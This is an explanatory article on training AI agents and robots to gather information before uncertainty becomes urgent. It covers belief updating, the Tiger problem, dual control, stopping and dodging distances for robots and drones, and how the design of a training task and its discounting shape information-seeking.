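# Training agents to reduce their own uncertainty before it becomes urgent

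## What it means to reduce uncertainty early

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions toward a goal. Examples include robots, game-playing programs and chatbots that can run software. Most agents act without seeing everything that matters. They could find out some of what they miss by looking, asking or testing, and how well they do often depends on when they try. Control engineers began working on this problem in the 1960s, and today it also concerns people who train robots, game players and language models.

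A delivery robot on a pavement is nearing a corner where a wall hides the side street. It can slow down and swing wide, which lets it see into the street while it still has room to stop, or it can hold its speed and brake if something appears. Holding its speed usually gets it there sooner, but if a cyclist comes out, it may be unable to brake or steer in time to avoid a crash. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) staged this situation in *OcclusionCBF* with two small wheeled robots and a wall. A controller that accounted only for visible obstacles kept its robot on course until the other robot came into view, then reacted too late and hit it. A controller that accounted for possible unseen obstacles steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything and reached its goal.

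The robot at the corner faces a partially observable task, meaning that its current observation does not reveal everything that affects the outcome. Its camera image is the same whether or not the side street is empty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the standard mathematical description of such tasks from operations research into AI. The description lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the chance of each next state after each action, the rewards, and the chance of each observation in each state. Because the agent cannot see the true state, it keeps a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states given what it has seen and done. It needs these probabilities, and not only the most likely state, because it must know how uncertain it is to tell when to stop and gather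 information, for example by reading a map.

Bayes' rule turns each new observation into a new belief. If the agent held belief b, took action a and then observed o, its new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance that the world has arrived in s′. The factor before it measures how well s′ explains the observation, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that somebody is in the side street, and swings wide enough to see half of it. If somebody is there, the robot has a 50% chance of seeing them. It sees nobody, so its belief falls to 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 5%. Some doubt remains because somebody could be in the half it hasn't seen.

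Swinging wide was a look, which here means any action taken wholly or partly to gain information, such as moving a camera, opening a drawer, waiting to watch, or asking a question. The mathematics does not distinguish looks from other actions. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength, since nearly every action both provides information and has other effects. Stopping to ask the way also takes time, and a robot that drives on may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing.

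Whether a look is worth taking depends on the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns a fact before deciding, not counting what it takes to learn it. A fact has value only if it could change the decision, and then it may be worth a good deal. In an experiment in *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a car had to turn left across two lanes while a stopped vehicle blocked its view. It waited until it could see and arrived 3.8 seconds later than the same car with complete knowledge of the traffic. That delay is a rough measure of what the missing information was worth on that trip, though turning without it could have had much worse consequences.

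Looking helps only with epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more information could remove. The robot can find out whether a cyclist is behind the wall right now by moving to a better vantage point. It can't find out whether a gust of wind will push the cyclist sideways two seconds from now, which for its purposes is chance, but it can leave more room in case that happens.

Uncertainty is urgent when the next decision depends on it and no time remains to resolve it without loss. The robot is as uncertain about the side street from one metre away as from thirty, but it has fewer possible responses as it gets closer. Kim and colleagues stress that slow sensing is only part of the problem, because a robot can reach a state from which no permitted steering or braking avoids a collision once the hidden obstacle appears. The point of no return is the last moment when some available action still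 avoids the bad outcome, and it depends largely on stopping distance. Reducing uncertainty early means resolving it before that point, with enough time left to use the answer.

### The Tiger problem with a deadline

A small puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues makes these ideas exact. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen for a penalty of 1 point, and what it hears indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

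In the original problem, the agent never has to open a door. With one step left and no idea where the tiger is, its best move is to listen again, because listening always loses 1 while opening a random door loses 45 on average. Opening a door on that last step is better only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Keeping the doors shut corresponds to stopping at the corner, which a robot moving too fast can no longer do. To match the robot's situation, the problem needs a deadline that forces the agent to open a door after a fixed number of listens.

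If p is the chance of picking the right door, the expected payoff at the door is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Each listen subtracts 1 from that. With no listening, p is 0.5 and the total is −45. After one listen, p is 0.85, the expected payoff at the door is −6.5, and the total is −7.5. With three listens, the agent goes with the majority, which is right if all three reports are correct (0.85³, or 0.614) or exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 0.325). That makes p 0.939, the expected payoff at the door 3.3, and the total +0.3. The calculation for longer runs is the same.

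| Listens before the deadline | Chance of the right door | Expected payoff at the door | Cost of listening | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 93.9% | +3.3 | 3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 97.3% | +7.1 | 5 | +2.1 |
| 7 | 98.8% | +8.7 | 7 | +1.7 |
| 9 | 99.4% | +9.4 | 9 | +0.4 |

An agent can lose by starting to listen too late. Suppose it has time for five listens but idles, without penalty, through the first four. Listening still carries the same small penalty and is just as accurate, but only one chance remains, so the agent can expect −7.5 instead of the +2.1 it could have had. Its final decision is still sound, because it chooses the better door given what it knows by then.

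The agent can also lose by listening too many times. The sixth and seventh listens together add about 1.6 to the expected payoff from opening a door, but they deduct 2 from the total. After eleven listens the agent is certain to finish with a negative total, because even a guaranteed prize of 10 would not make up for the 11 deducted for listening.

The table omits even numbers of listens. A second listen has no value on its own, because it either agrees with the first, and the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway, or contradicts it and returns the odds to fifty-fifty. The chance of choosing the right door stays at 85%, and the total drops to −8.5. The second listen is worthwhile only because it makes a third one useful. An agent that evaluated each listen separately, one step ahead, would stop after the first and open a door at an expected loss. The benefit of looking early often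 appears only after several looks, so a calculation that considers one look at a time misses it.

An agent can also do better by deciding when to stop listening based on what it has heard, instead of fixing the number of listens in advance. Where the game restarts after each opened door and later rewards count for somewhat less, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy listens until one side is ahead by two. Applied to a single door with no deadline, that rule picks correctly 97% of the time, needs 2.7 listens on average and is worth about +4.0, nearly double the value of the best fixed number of listens. When each listen is right only 65% of the time, the best policy waits for a lead of five, which takes about fifteen listens on average. An agent with weak sensors therefore has to start much sooner to be ready by the same deadline.

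### Three origins

The earliest version of this idea comes from control engineering, the study of how to steer a machine or process using feedback from its measurements. Starting in 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published a series of papers on what he called dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that a controller working on a process it does not fully understand must both push the process toward the target and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. Machine-learning researchers now call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. One can in principle compute the ideal balance by working backwards from the final step, but the calculation is nearly always too large. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Feldbaum ended the series in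 1963 by naming approximate methods as the most important problem for the immediate future.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show with a one-line system why plain prudence will not do the job. A quantity x moves according to

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + b uₖ + noise

where u is the control and the target is zero. The controller knows a but not b, the strength of its own controls. It has only an estimate μ with variance σ². A controller that treats the estimate as the truth can overshoot badly. A cautious one, which minimises the expected cost of the next step alone, sets

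u = −a μ x ÷ (U + σ² + μ²)

where U is the price of using the controls. The more uncertain it is, the larger σ² and the gentler the action. But the controller learns about b only by acting. If Q is the variance of the noise, the uncertainty after one step is σ²Q ÷ (u²σ² + Q), and when u is zero this is just σ² again. A sufficiently unsure controller therefore does almost nothing, learns almost nothing and stays unsure, even while x is far from its target. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. A delivery robot with the same defect would wait at the corner all afternoon.

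The cautious formula is still optimal for the last step, when the controller can no longer use anything it learns. Probing helps only when at least two steps remain. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the best first action was a deliberate push to one side or the other.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits the cost of a control action into a part that rewards caution and a part that rewards probing. It reports simulations of seven versions of a two-step problem, with 10,000 runs for each action tried. In six of the seven, caution outweighed probing, and in several of those a method that never planned to learn came close to the optimum because its ordinary actions happened to teach it enough. The exception was a case in which the controller's best guess was that its controls had no effect. Four methods, two of them designed to learn, did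 nothing on the first step and had an average cost of 24.1. The method that valued future information did act on the first step, and its average cost was 18.7, against an optimum of 17.6. These results suggest that deliberately seeking information matters most when normal activity would not reveal the answer, though a two-step problem gives planning ahead little chance to help.

Decision analysis provides a way to value information. In 1966 the American engineer Ronald Howard imagined a firm bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid, and asked what the firm should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it. The answer is the firm's expected profit if it learns that bid first, minus its expected profit from the best bid it can make without knowing it. In the Tiger problem, when the agent must open a door, a clairvoyant raises the expected reward from −45 to +10, a gain of 55. A single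 listen, though sometimes wrong, raises it by 38.5 before subtracting the 1-point penalty for listening.

Robotics took up this question through machine vision, which in the 1980s mostly meant analysing pictures that somebody else had taken. Bajcsy wrote "We do not just see, we look" in *Active Perception*, the 1988 paper that gave the field its name. Active perception means controlling one's own sensors or movements in order to perceive better. Earlier, a 1970 Stanford doctoral thesis had a computer adjust its own camera, and in 1971 two researchers suggested that a machine unsure of an object might walk round it or prod it. In *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016), Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos tightened the definition to require that an active perceiver know why it wishes to sense, and then choose what to perceive and how, when and where to do it. Because the perceiver must know why it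 is sensing, a fixed, prearranged scanning routine does not qualify by their account, however much it picks up. In their survey *From Reactive to Active Sensing* (2023), Veiga and Renoux add that if an agent can reason about its own knowledge, it can also decide that looking is not worthwhile.

Recent work on blind corners combines these three lines of research. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (Johnson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for off-road vehicles that predicts how much hidden ground the vehicle would get to see along each path it considers. The controller gets no separate reward for seeing more, so it reduces uncertainty only where that improves the drive. In one simulated off-road scenario, it succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 8% for a controller that ignored the uncertainty, and none of the new controller's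 failures was a collision.

### Learning the world and finding out the facts

That vehicle plans each look afresh, using a model that engineers gave it. A trained agent has to acquire the habit of looking, and it learns in two different senses. During training, it learns how the world works, such as that listening is fairly reliable, that opening the tiger's door brings a large penalty, and that people step out from behind walls. After training, it has to learn the facts of the current episode, such as which door hides the tiger.

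The theory can treat uncertainty about the present state and uncertainty about the model alike. Klenske and Hennig put the system's unknown state and the unknown constants that govern it into one list and apply the same rules of inference to all of it. But the classic works differ in what the agent doesn't know. In the Tiger problem, the agent has a complete and correct model of its world and is uncertain only about the present state. Feldbaum's controller lacks the model, as does the agent in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021). The simplest example in that paper is a set of coins with unknown biases, where the agent learns something lasting about a coin from each toss and can use it on every later toss.

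In practice, the two differ in whether the fact changes between episodes. If a fact holds across all training episodes, an agent can learn it once and store it in its trained parameters. If it changes from one episode to the next, the agent must observe it each time and remember it long enough to use it. A million rounds of the Tiger problem will teach an agent that listening is worthwhile, but not where the tiger will be in the next round. If the tiger were always behind the left door in training, the agent would learn to open the right door immediately, and would score perfectly without ever learning to listen.

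The stakes also differ between training and deployment. In training, a simulated robot that drives into the side street too fast loses some reward, learns from the crash, and starts again. Klenske and Hennig point out that when a problem restarts many times under the same rules, relatively simple exploration can work well, such as giving a bonus for trying uncertain options. In a single continuing run, the agent can't count on getting back to familiar ground, so it has to explore carefully. A deployed robot at a real corner gets only a single run, so it has to look safely, with little effort, and early enough to act on what it sees.

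Exploring widely in training is therefore different from looking early in deployment. A curious agent may visit every street on the map during training and still end up with a policy that takes blind corners at full speed. An agent that merely copies a careful driver may slow down at corners without having explored anything. Some facts concern both how the environment works in general and the current trip. For example, brakes wear, so how well a robot's brakes grip today is a fact of both kinds. If the brakes were the same in every training run, the agent will have taken their strength for granted, but if they varied, it had reason to learn to test them before reaching a hill.

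## When fast reactions are enough and when they are not

Training an agent to look ahead takes work, because someone has to build tasks where looking ahead helps, choose the rewards, and check that the agent still looks ahead outside training. A designer should therefore ask first whether the agent could simply react quickly enough. Many machines work well by reacting alone, such as a lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger. For a fast-moving robot, the answer depends first on how far it can see and how quickly it can stop.

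### Sight distance and stopping distance

Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at speed v when a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance d. At first nothing changes, because the sensor, the computer and the brakes all need time. The reaction latency, τ, is the delay between a danger becoming detectable and the response taking effect, and the robot covers a distance vτ during it. Then it brakes at a constant rate a and comes to rest after v ÷ a seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of v, so it travels a further v² ÷ 2a. It stops in time only if

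d > vτ + v² ÷ 2a

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop within the distance it can see:

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

If the robot brakes at 5 m/s² and has a latency of 0.1 seconds, a clear view of 6 m lets it travel at about 7.3 m/s and still stop in time. Removing all the latency would raise that speed only to about 7.7 m/s. Swinging wide at the corner gives the robot a longer view, and with a view of 11 m and the original latency, it can travel at 10 m/s.

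| Reaction latency | Top speed with a 3 m view | Top speed with a 6 m view | Top speed with an 11 m view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 10.5 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 5.0 m/s | 7.3 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 3.5 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 8.3 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.4 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 4.5 m/s |

Latency matters far more in the bottom row. The two parts of the stopping distance are equal when v = 2aτ. Faster reactions help a good deal below that speed, because the robot travels farther while reacting than while braking, but above it braking takes up most of the distance. With a latency of 0.1 seconds, the two parts are equal at 1 m/s, a slow walk. *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation Problem* (Kelly, 1994) makes the same comparison for a military off-road vehicle that took about two seconds to react. For that vehicle the two parts were equal at 20 m/s, above every speed Kelly considered,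 so cutting latency was well worthwhile. Some of the delay arose because an obstacle could appear just after the software had started processing an older image, and the vehicle then needed two full processing cycles before it sent the command to brake.

The inequality applies only to an obstacle that stands still. A cyclist riding towards the robot at 4 m/s also closes the gap while the robot reacts and brakes. With the 6 m view and 0.1 seconds of latency, the robot can then travel at no more than about 4.2 m/s and still stop before they meet. Removing the latency would raise that limit to 4.7 m/s, while extending the view to 11 m instead would raise it to 6.7 m/s.

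### Dodging instead of stopping

A drone can often swerve where a wheeled robot would have to stop. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how latency limits speed in that case. Their model robot flies among static obstacles and has to reach its destination as soon as possible, so it never slows down. It can only accelerate sideways, up to a fixed limit a. To clear an obstacle, it must move sideways by a distance r in the time it takes to cover its detection range R. If it speeds up over the first half of the sidestep and slows down over the second, the move takes 2√(r ÷ a) seconds, which gives a top speed of

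v = R ÷ (τ + 2√(r ÷ a))

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) applies this formula to a drone that detects obstacles at 2 m, accelerates sideways at 10 m/s² and has to clear 0.8 m. Its maximum speed is 3.38 m/s with an ordinary camera (26 ms latency), 3.43 m/s with a stereo camera (17 ms) and 3.49 m/s with an event camera (7 ms). Switching from the ordinary camera to the event camera cuts latency by almost three-quarters but adds only about 3% to the speed, because the sidestep takes 0.57 seconds with either camera. Doubling the detection range would double the speed. Latency matters more for a very agile drone. With a sideways acceleration of 200 m/s², the same switch adds 14%. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the model to include the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways,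 which lowers the maximum speed further.

A drone built by researchers at the University of Zurich shows how effective fast reactions can be. It uses event cameras, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness as soon as it happens, without waiting for a full picture. The drone detected incoming objects in 3.5 milliseconds, according to The Robot Report's *Drone detects & avoids obstacles in 3.5 milliseconds* (2020), while drones with ordinary cameras typically take 20 to 40 milliseconds to process an image and react. It dodged objects more than 90% of the time, including a ball thrown from 3 m away at 10 m/s. That ball arrives in 0.3 seconds, so saving 36 milliseconds lets a drone with constant sideways acceleration move about 30% farther before impact, which can easily be enough to avoid a hit. Foresight would have helped little here because the drone had no ball to detect until someone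 threw it.

The 3.5 milliseconds cover only part of the reaction. Mandaokar and Rinner point out that the system first collected signals for 10 milliseconds, and that the figure leaves out estimating the object's position and issuing the command to dodge. Their own drone used radar and was slower, typically taking 50 to 75 milliseconds from first detection to command, but it avoided the ball in all 59 test manoeuvres. When hovering outdoors, it began its dodges with the ball 8 to 9.5 m away on average, compared with about 3 m for the event-camera drone. The two teams used different drones and throws, so the comparison is not a controlled one, but it agrees with the formula, which gives range more weight than latency.

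When several dangers arrive together, a quick choice can be a poor one. *OmniRisk* (2026) tested planners in simulation with six obstacles moving at 10 m/s. One planner took about 18 milliseconds and never missed a deadline, but it adjusted a single path and succeeded between 3% and 19% of the time. The paper's own planner took about 46 milliseconds and missed 3% of its deadlines, but it compared many possible paths using risk estimates it had learned beforehand, and it succeeded 84% of the time.

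### A speed that no reaction can rescue

The formulas for braking and dodging deal with one obstacle. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, considered an endless forest of randomly placed trees. In their simplest model, a bird flies forward at a constant speed and can move sideways up to some maximum speed, changing direction instantly. They proved that above a critical forward speed, the bird is certain to hit a tree eventually however it chooses its path, even though it knows where every tree is. Below that speed, a path that avoids every tree is certain to exist.

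Each tree has a wedge of space in front of it from which the bird can no longer avoid the tree, and the wedge grows longer as the bird flies faster. Where two wedges overlap, they create another area from which the bird could avoid either tree but not both. Above the critical speed, which is zero in a dense enough forest, these areas join up and leave nowhere safe to fly.

Better eyes and quicker reactions cannot raise this limit, because the bird in the model already has perfect information and responds at once. It could stay below the limit only by flying more slowly or having a more agile body. A crash is certain above the limit only if the flight is endless, so a faster bird might still get through a small wood. Below the limit, a safe path is guaranteed to exist, but a bird that sees only the nearest trees may not find it. Karaman and Frazzoli left that case to future work.

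In MIT News' *Speed limit for birds*, Frazzoli says that engineers usually have drones fly slowly enough to stop within the range of their sensors. He suspects that a goshawk flies faster than that because it has a sense of how dense the forest is and can count on finding another opening. Off-piste skiers do the same. Kelly noticed that motorists, similarly, often drove too fast to stop for a stationary obstacle just round a bend in the highway. The goshawk, skiers and motorists all rely on general knowledge of their surroundings instead of seeing what lies ahead. This works when the surroundings are typical, but fails when, for example, a car has broken down round the bend.

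### What fast learned flight has achieved

Trained controllers now react very well. In 2025 an autonomous drone won a major race and beat three former human world champions (DeGeurin, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, 2026). Its Dutch developers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a small neural network that commands the motors directly. The network issues 500 commands a second, and the drone reached 100 km/h with a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors (张, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, 2026). A race course suits fast reactions because the organisers put the gates where pilots can see them and nobody steps into the drone's path from behind them.

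Forests are harder, though most of the obstacles are still visible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, flew a trained drone through woodland at up to 7.5 m/s. In less than a tenth of a millisecond, a safety filter checks each command and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that prevents a collision. The filter uses the nearest obstacle detected by the depth camera, so its guarantee does not cover obstacles hidden behind trees.

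Drones still fail more often when they fly faster or through more clutter. The policy in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) succeeded on nearly 99% of flights at about 6 m/s among 100 obstacles, but its success rate dropped noticeably above 8 m/s among 300 obstacles. A conventional laser-guided drone in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) completed all 15 flights through a difficult northern forest at a target speed of 1 m/s, but only 5 of 15 at 2 m/s.

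In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), a trained drone flew through a forest with about one tree per square metre. It reached about 5 m/s in the more open parts and slowed to about 3 m/s in the densest. The drone could see the trees closing in, so we can't tell from this flight whether it would also slow down for a corner that looked empty.

Cameras are part of the problem because their useful detection range is typically less than 5 m (*LOONG*, 2026). That range would limit the delivery robot, with its 0.1 seconds of latency, to 6.6 m/s. A drone called SUPER instead uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and has a range of up to 70 m (University of Hong Kong [HKU], 2025). SUPER flies at more than 20 m/s and computes two paths every time it plans (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs*, 2025). One goes through space it has not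 yet fully observed, for speed, and the other stays entirely within space known to be free. As well as reacting quickly, SUPER therefore has a way out ready before anything goes wrong. Its failure rate was about 36 times lower than that of the methods it was compared with.

### Planning against habit

An opponent that moves in and out of sight poses a different problem from a tree. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. The predator started in a random place, chased the prey with some randomness, and kept track of where the prey might be when it was out of sight. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves.

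The prey chose its moves by planning or by habit. When it planned, it imagined sequences of moves by itself and the predator, covering up to 5,000 states, and it planned again after each real move. With all four directions open, even 5,000 states reach only about six moves ahead, but the shortest route to safety took fourteen. When it relied on habit, it picked from a collection of routes that had previously kept the best planner alive, favouring those that had worked well before. It then followed the chosen route to the end.

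Mugan and MacIver first varied how far the prey could see in an open arena, which stood in for open water. Seeing farther raised survival and made extra planning more useful. But habit did about as well as the most thorough planning at all five visual ranges, because the successful escapes were much alike, with the prey running along the edge of the arena.

Then they added obstacles in 200 random layouts and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Habit again did as well as planning when there was little clutter or a great deal of it, because the successful routes varied little in both cases. With a moderate amount of clutter, where open ground lies next to cover, habit did significantly worse because the best route depended on what the predator did next. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles, sometimes moving back and forth to stay out of view, and used cover to lure the predator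 the wrong way.

Planning helped only when the prey had good information. When the researchers cut the prey's sight to between one and five cells in the layouts with the most varied escape routes, planning did no better than habit had done with long sight. The prey often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes. A hybrid prey that followed habit in enclosed areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones survived about as often as one that planned all the time.

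The simulation contained no prey that reacted fast, so it does not show that foresight beats fast reactions. Once the habit prey had set off, it kept to its route even if the predator moved into its path. An agent that watched the predator and dodged at every step, without thinking further ahead, might have done much better. Mugan and MacIver chose fixed routes to isolate the effect of repeating a learned sequence, so they compared a plan that the prey kept revising with one that it never revised. The predator also stayed still while the planning prey thought, which gave the prey as much time as it needed.

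In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), Espinosa, Wink and colleagues had two laboratory mice cross a six-sided arena, 2.34 m at its widest, while a robot hunted them among obstacles. The robot blew a puff of air at any mouse that came within 27.5 cm, which counted as a capture. The mice avoided capture in 86% of 230 runs. The researchers then replaced the mice with a computer-controlled prey that moved at the same average speed. It crossed from one grid cell to the next in about 150 milliseconds, so it had at most that long to choose each move.

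In simulation, a standard planning method had to examine 175,000 branches per move to match the mice, but the hardware could examine only about 1,000 in the time available. The researchers' method, which considered only routes between places where enclosed ground meets open ground, needed about 100. Over 100 runs against the real robot, it survived about as often as the mice, while the standard method did not.

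Two mice are a small sample, and the researchers gave the planner the positions of the obstacles and a model of the robot's behaviour. They also programmed it to plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can produce the same behaviour. Testing that would require comparing trained agents with real mice. The experiment does show that planning can be fast enough for an emergency, since an agent can plan within 150 milliseconds if it knows which places are worth the effort.

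### Deciding whether a task needs foresight

A designer has to know where the point of no return lies, and engineers compute it with reachability analysis. They start with the set of states that count as failure, such as the robot and the cyclist being in the same place, and work backwards. They add a state to the set if, whatever the agent does there, the rest of the world could respond in a way that leads into the set. They repeat this until the set stops growing, and its edge is the point of no return. For a robot braking in front of a stationary obstacle, the set contains every combination of speed and distance that breaks the stopping inequality. The traps in Karaman and Frazzoli's forest are the same kind of set.

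The full calculation soon becomes too large because each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states, so engineers often use a cautious approximation. Mandaokar and Rinner calculate a critical distance by adding a safety margin to the distance the obstacle closes while the drone reacts and moves aside. For a ball coming straight at their drone at 6 m/s, the critical distance is 2.84 m. If the radar first detects the ball at 1.5 m, escape is not guaranteed, though the drone may still manage it. In 15 outdoor encounters during forward flight, the drone dodged every ball, but in only eight did it start dodging before the ball reached the critical distance. The formula assumes a direct hit and ignores the drone's own braking.

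The calculation has to allow for dangers that may be out of sight. The controller in *OA-MPPI* (2026) treats the space behind a corner as a forbidden zone that expands at 0.3 or 0.4 m/s, as if someone might be walking slowly out of it. In all three test layouts, the drone took a longer path and arrived later than with a controller that ignored hidden space. A planner from MIT, which Kardoudi describes in *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (2026), builds a safe corridor around the places obstacles could move to.

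Fast reactions are enough if every danger becomes visible before the point of no return, if a safe response exists from every state the agent may enter, and if errors can be undone.

Fast reactions are enough only when a robot can detect an obstacle in time and has room to avoid it. In open sky, a drone can usually see far enough ahead. The system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) can reliably detect a six-rotor drone 287 m away, which leaves about 14 seconds in a head-on encounter. But a robot with blind spots can miss an obstacle even when nothing blocks the view. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) describes a drone that never began to turn because the obstacle lay where none of its sensors pointed. In a narrow alley, a robot has no room to swerve even if it sees the danger. SUPER avoids this problem by always keeping a path through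 space known to be free.

Errors need to be reversible because sensors miss things and models are wrong. If mistakes do little enough harm, fast reactions can be enough even when the other two requirements aren't met, as with the lift door. Engineers can sometimes reduce the harm. ETH Zurich's *New flexible drone can withstand collisions* (2026) presents a drone with a soft frame that gives way in a controlled manner when it hits something. This protects the drone, but a cyclist in its path might still be hurt.

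Whether the delivery robot passes depends partly on its speed. With a 3 m view into the side street, it fails at 7 m/s, but at 4 m/s it can stop for somebody standing there. A designer could set a speed limit low enough for the worst corner on the route and train no foresight, but the robot would then drive just as slowly on clear stretches. Foresight is worth training when bad corners are uncommon and the robot can tell from a distance where they are, so that it slows down only there and still resolves its uncertainty with some lead time.

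## Designing a training task in which looking early pays

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises an agent's reward, so an agent that loses reward by looking and gains nothing from it learns to stop looking. In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) trained agents to cross a small grid of ice with holes, where an agent could find out its position only by taking a measurement that reduced its reward. When every move went exactly as intended, agents trained with each of the four methods tested learned never to measure, and they reached the goal every time. When each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, agents trained with the researchers' own two methods measured between two and three times per crossing. An agent that had learned never to measure on the predictable ice would soon fall into a hole on the unpredictable ice.

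A delivery robot that trains among empty side streets will learn to ignore them in the same way. To give the robot a reason to look before it reaches the corner, a designer must make six choices about the training task.

| Design choice | In the delivery robot's training | What the robot may learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hide something that matters | Cyclists come out of some side streets and not others | To ignore side streets |
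| Make it discoverable | Swinging wide shows the robot the street | To gamble, or to crawl past every corner |
| Price the look | Swinging wide takes time | To swing wide even where it can already see |
| Let the chance to look expire | Past a certain point the robot can no longer stop | To look at the last moment |
| Make the later error costly | A crash loses far more than a detour | To accept some crashes |
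| Give the agent memory | A cyclist rides behind a parked van before reaching the corner | To forget what it saw |

### Hiding a fact and leaving a way to find it

An agent may not need the information that a designer hides from it. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, recommend training otherwise similar agents with more and less information and comparing their scores. If the scores don't differ, either the hidden information doesn't matter or something else, such as the size of the network, is limiting the agents. They ran this check on a popular set of simulated movement tasks that hide either the positions or the speeds of a body's parts. More often than not, agents with memory and partial information beat agents with full information and no memory. A high score on those tasks is therefore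 weak evidence that an agent copes well with missing information.

For the delivery robot, the designer can train one agent that always knows whether somebody is in the side street and another that can never find out. The gap between their scores is the value of that information, averaged over the training episodes. If the gap is zero, looking cannot improve the average score.

The fact also has to change between episodes, as the tiger's position does. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent measuring a fixed reward rule will measure less as its estimate improves. If the hidden state keeps changing at random, measuring can remain worthwhile even for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works.

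Some action, which may be an ordinary movement, must then reveal the fact while the agent can still use it. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) compares an agent whose observations are equally noisy everywhere with one whose observation noise depends on its position. In the second case, the best path can lead towards an option the agent does not currently prefer, because getting closer helps it decide whether to choose that option. An agent cannot learn to seek a better vantage point in a simulator that gives equally good views from everywhere.

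### A look that expires

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze in which the agent's chance to look expires almost immediately. The agent walks down a long corridor to a fork, and a sign at the near end of the corridor shows which branch holds the goal. The agent starts at the sign in the passive version and one step past it in the active version. Active episodes last just long enough for the agent to step back, read the sign, walk to the fork and turn, so an agent that sets off down the corridor and later goes back for the sign will run out of time.

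Agents built on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, solved the passive version even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, but they failed the active version at 250 steps. They could remember a sign for that long, and they did reach the fork, so Ni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty was credit assignment, meaning working out which earlier action led to a later reward. Stepping back earned nothing until the very end, when it raised the chance of success from 50% to 100%, and a good memory alone did not teach the agents to do it.

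### How discounting erases foresight

Most reinforcement learning also shrinks later rewards. It multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Suppose a look costs c now and has a probability p of averting a loss L that would arrive n steps later. The look is worth taking only if

γⁿ × p × L > c

If looking has a penalty of 1 and removes a 5% chance of losing 100, it prevents an average loss of 5 before discounting. That is five times the penalty, but looking stops being worthwhile once γⁿ falls below one-fifth.

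| Discount factor | The loss must lie within about | At ten decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 steps | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.95 | 31 steps | 3 seconds |
| 0.99 | 160 steps | 16 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,600 steps | 2.7 minutes |

An agent that skips a look beyond these limits has learned its task correctly, because the designer's discount factor gives the distant crash little weight. Increasing the loss from a crash helps little, since doubling it to 200 extends the limit by only about 14 steps at a discount factor of 0.95. Raising the discount factor helps much more, as does having the agent decide less often, so that each step covers more time.

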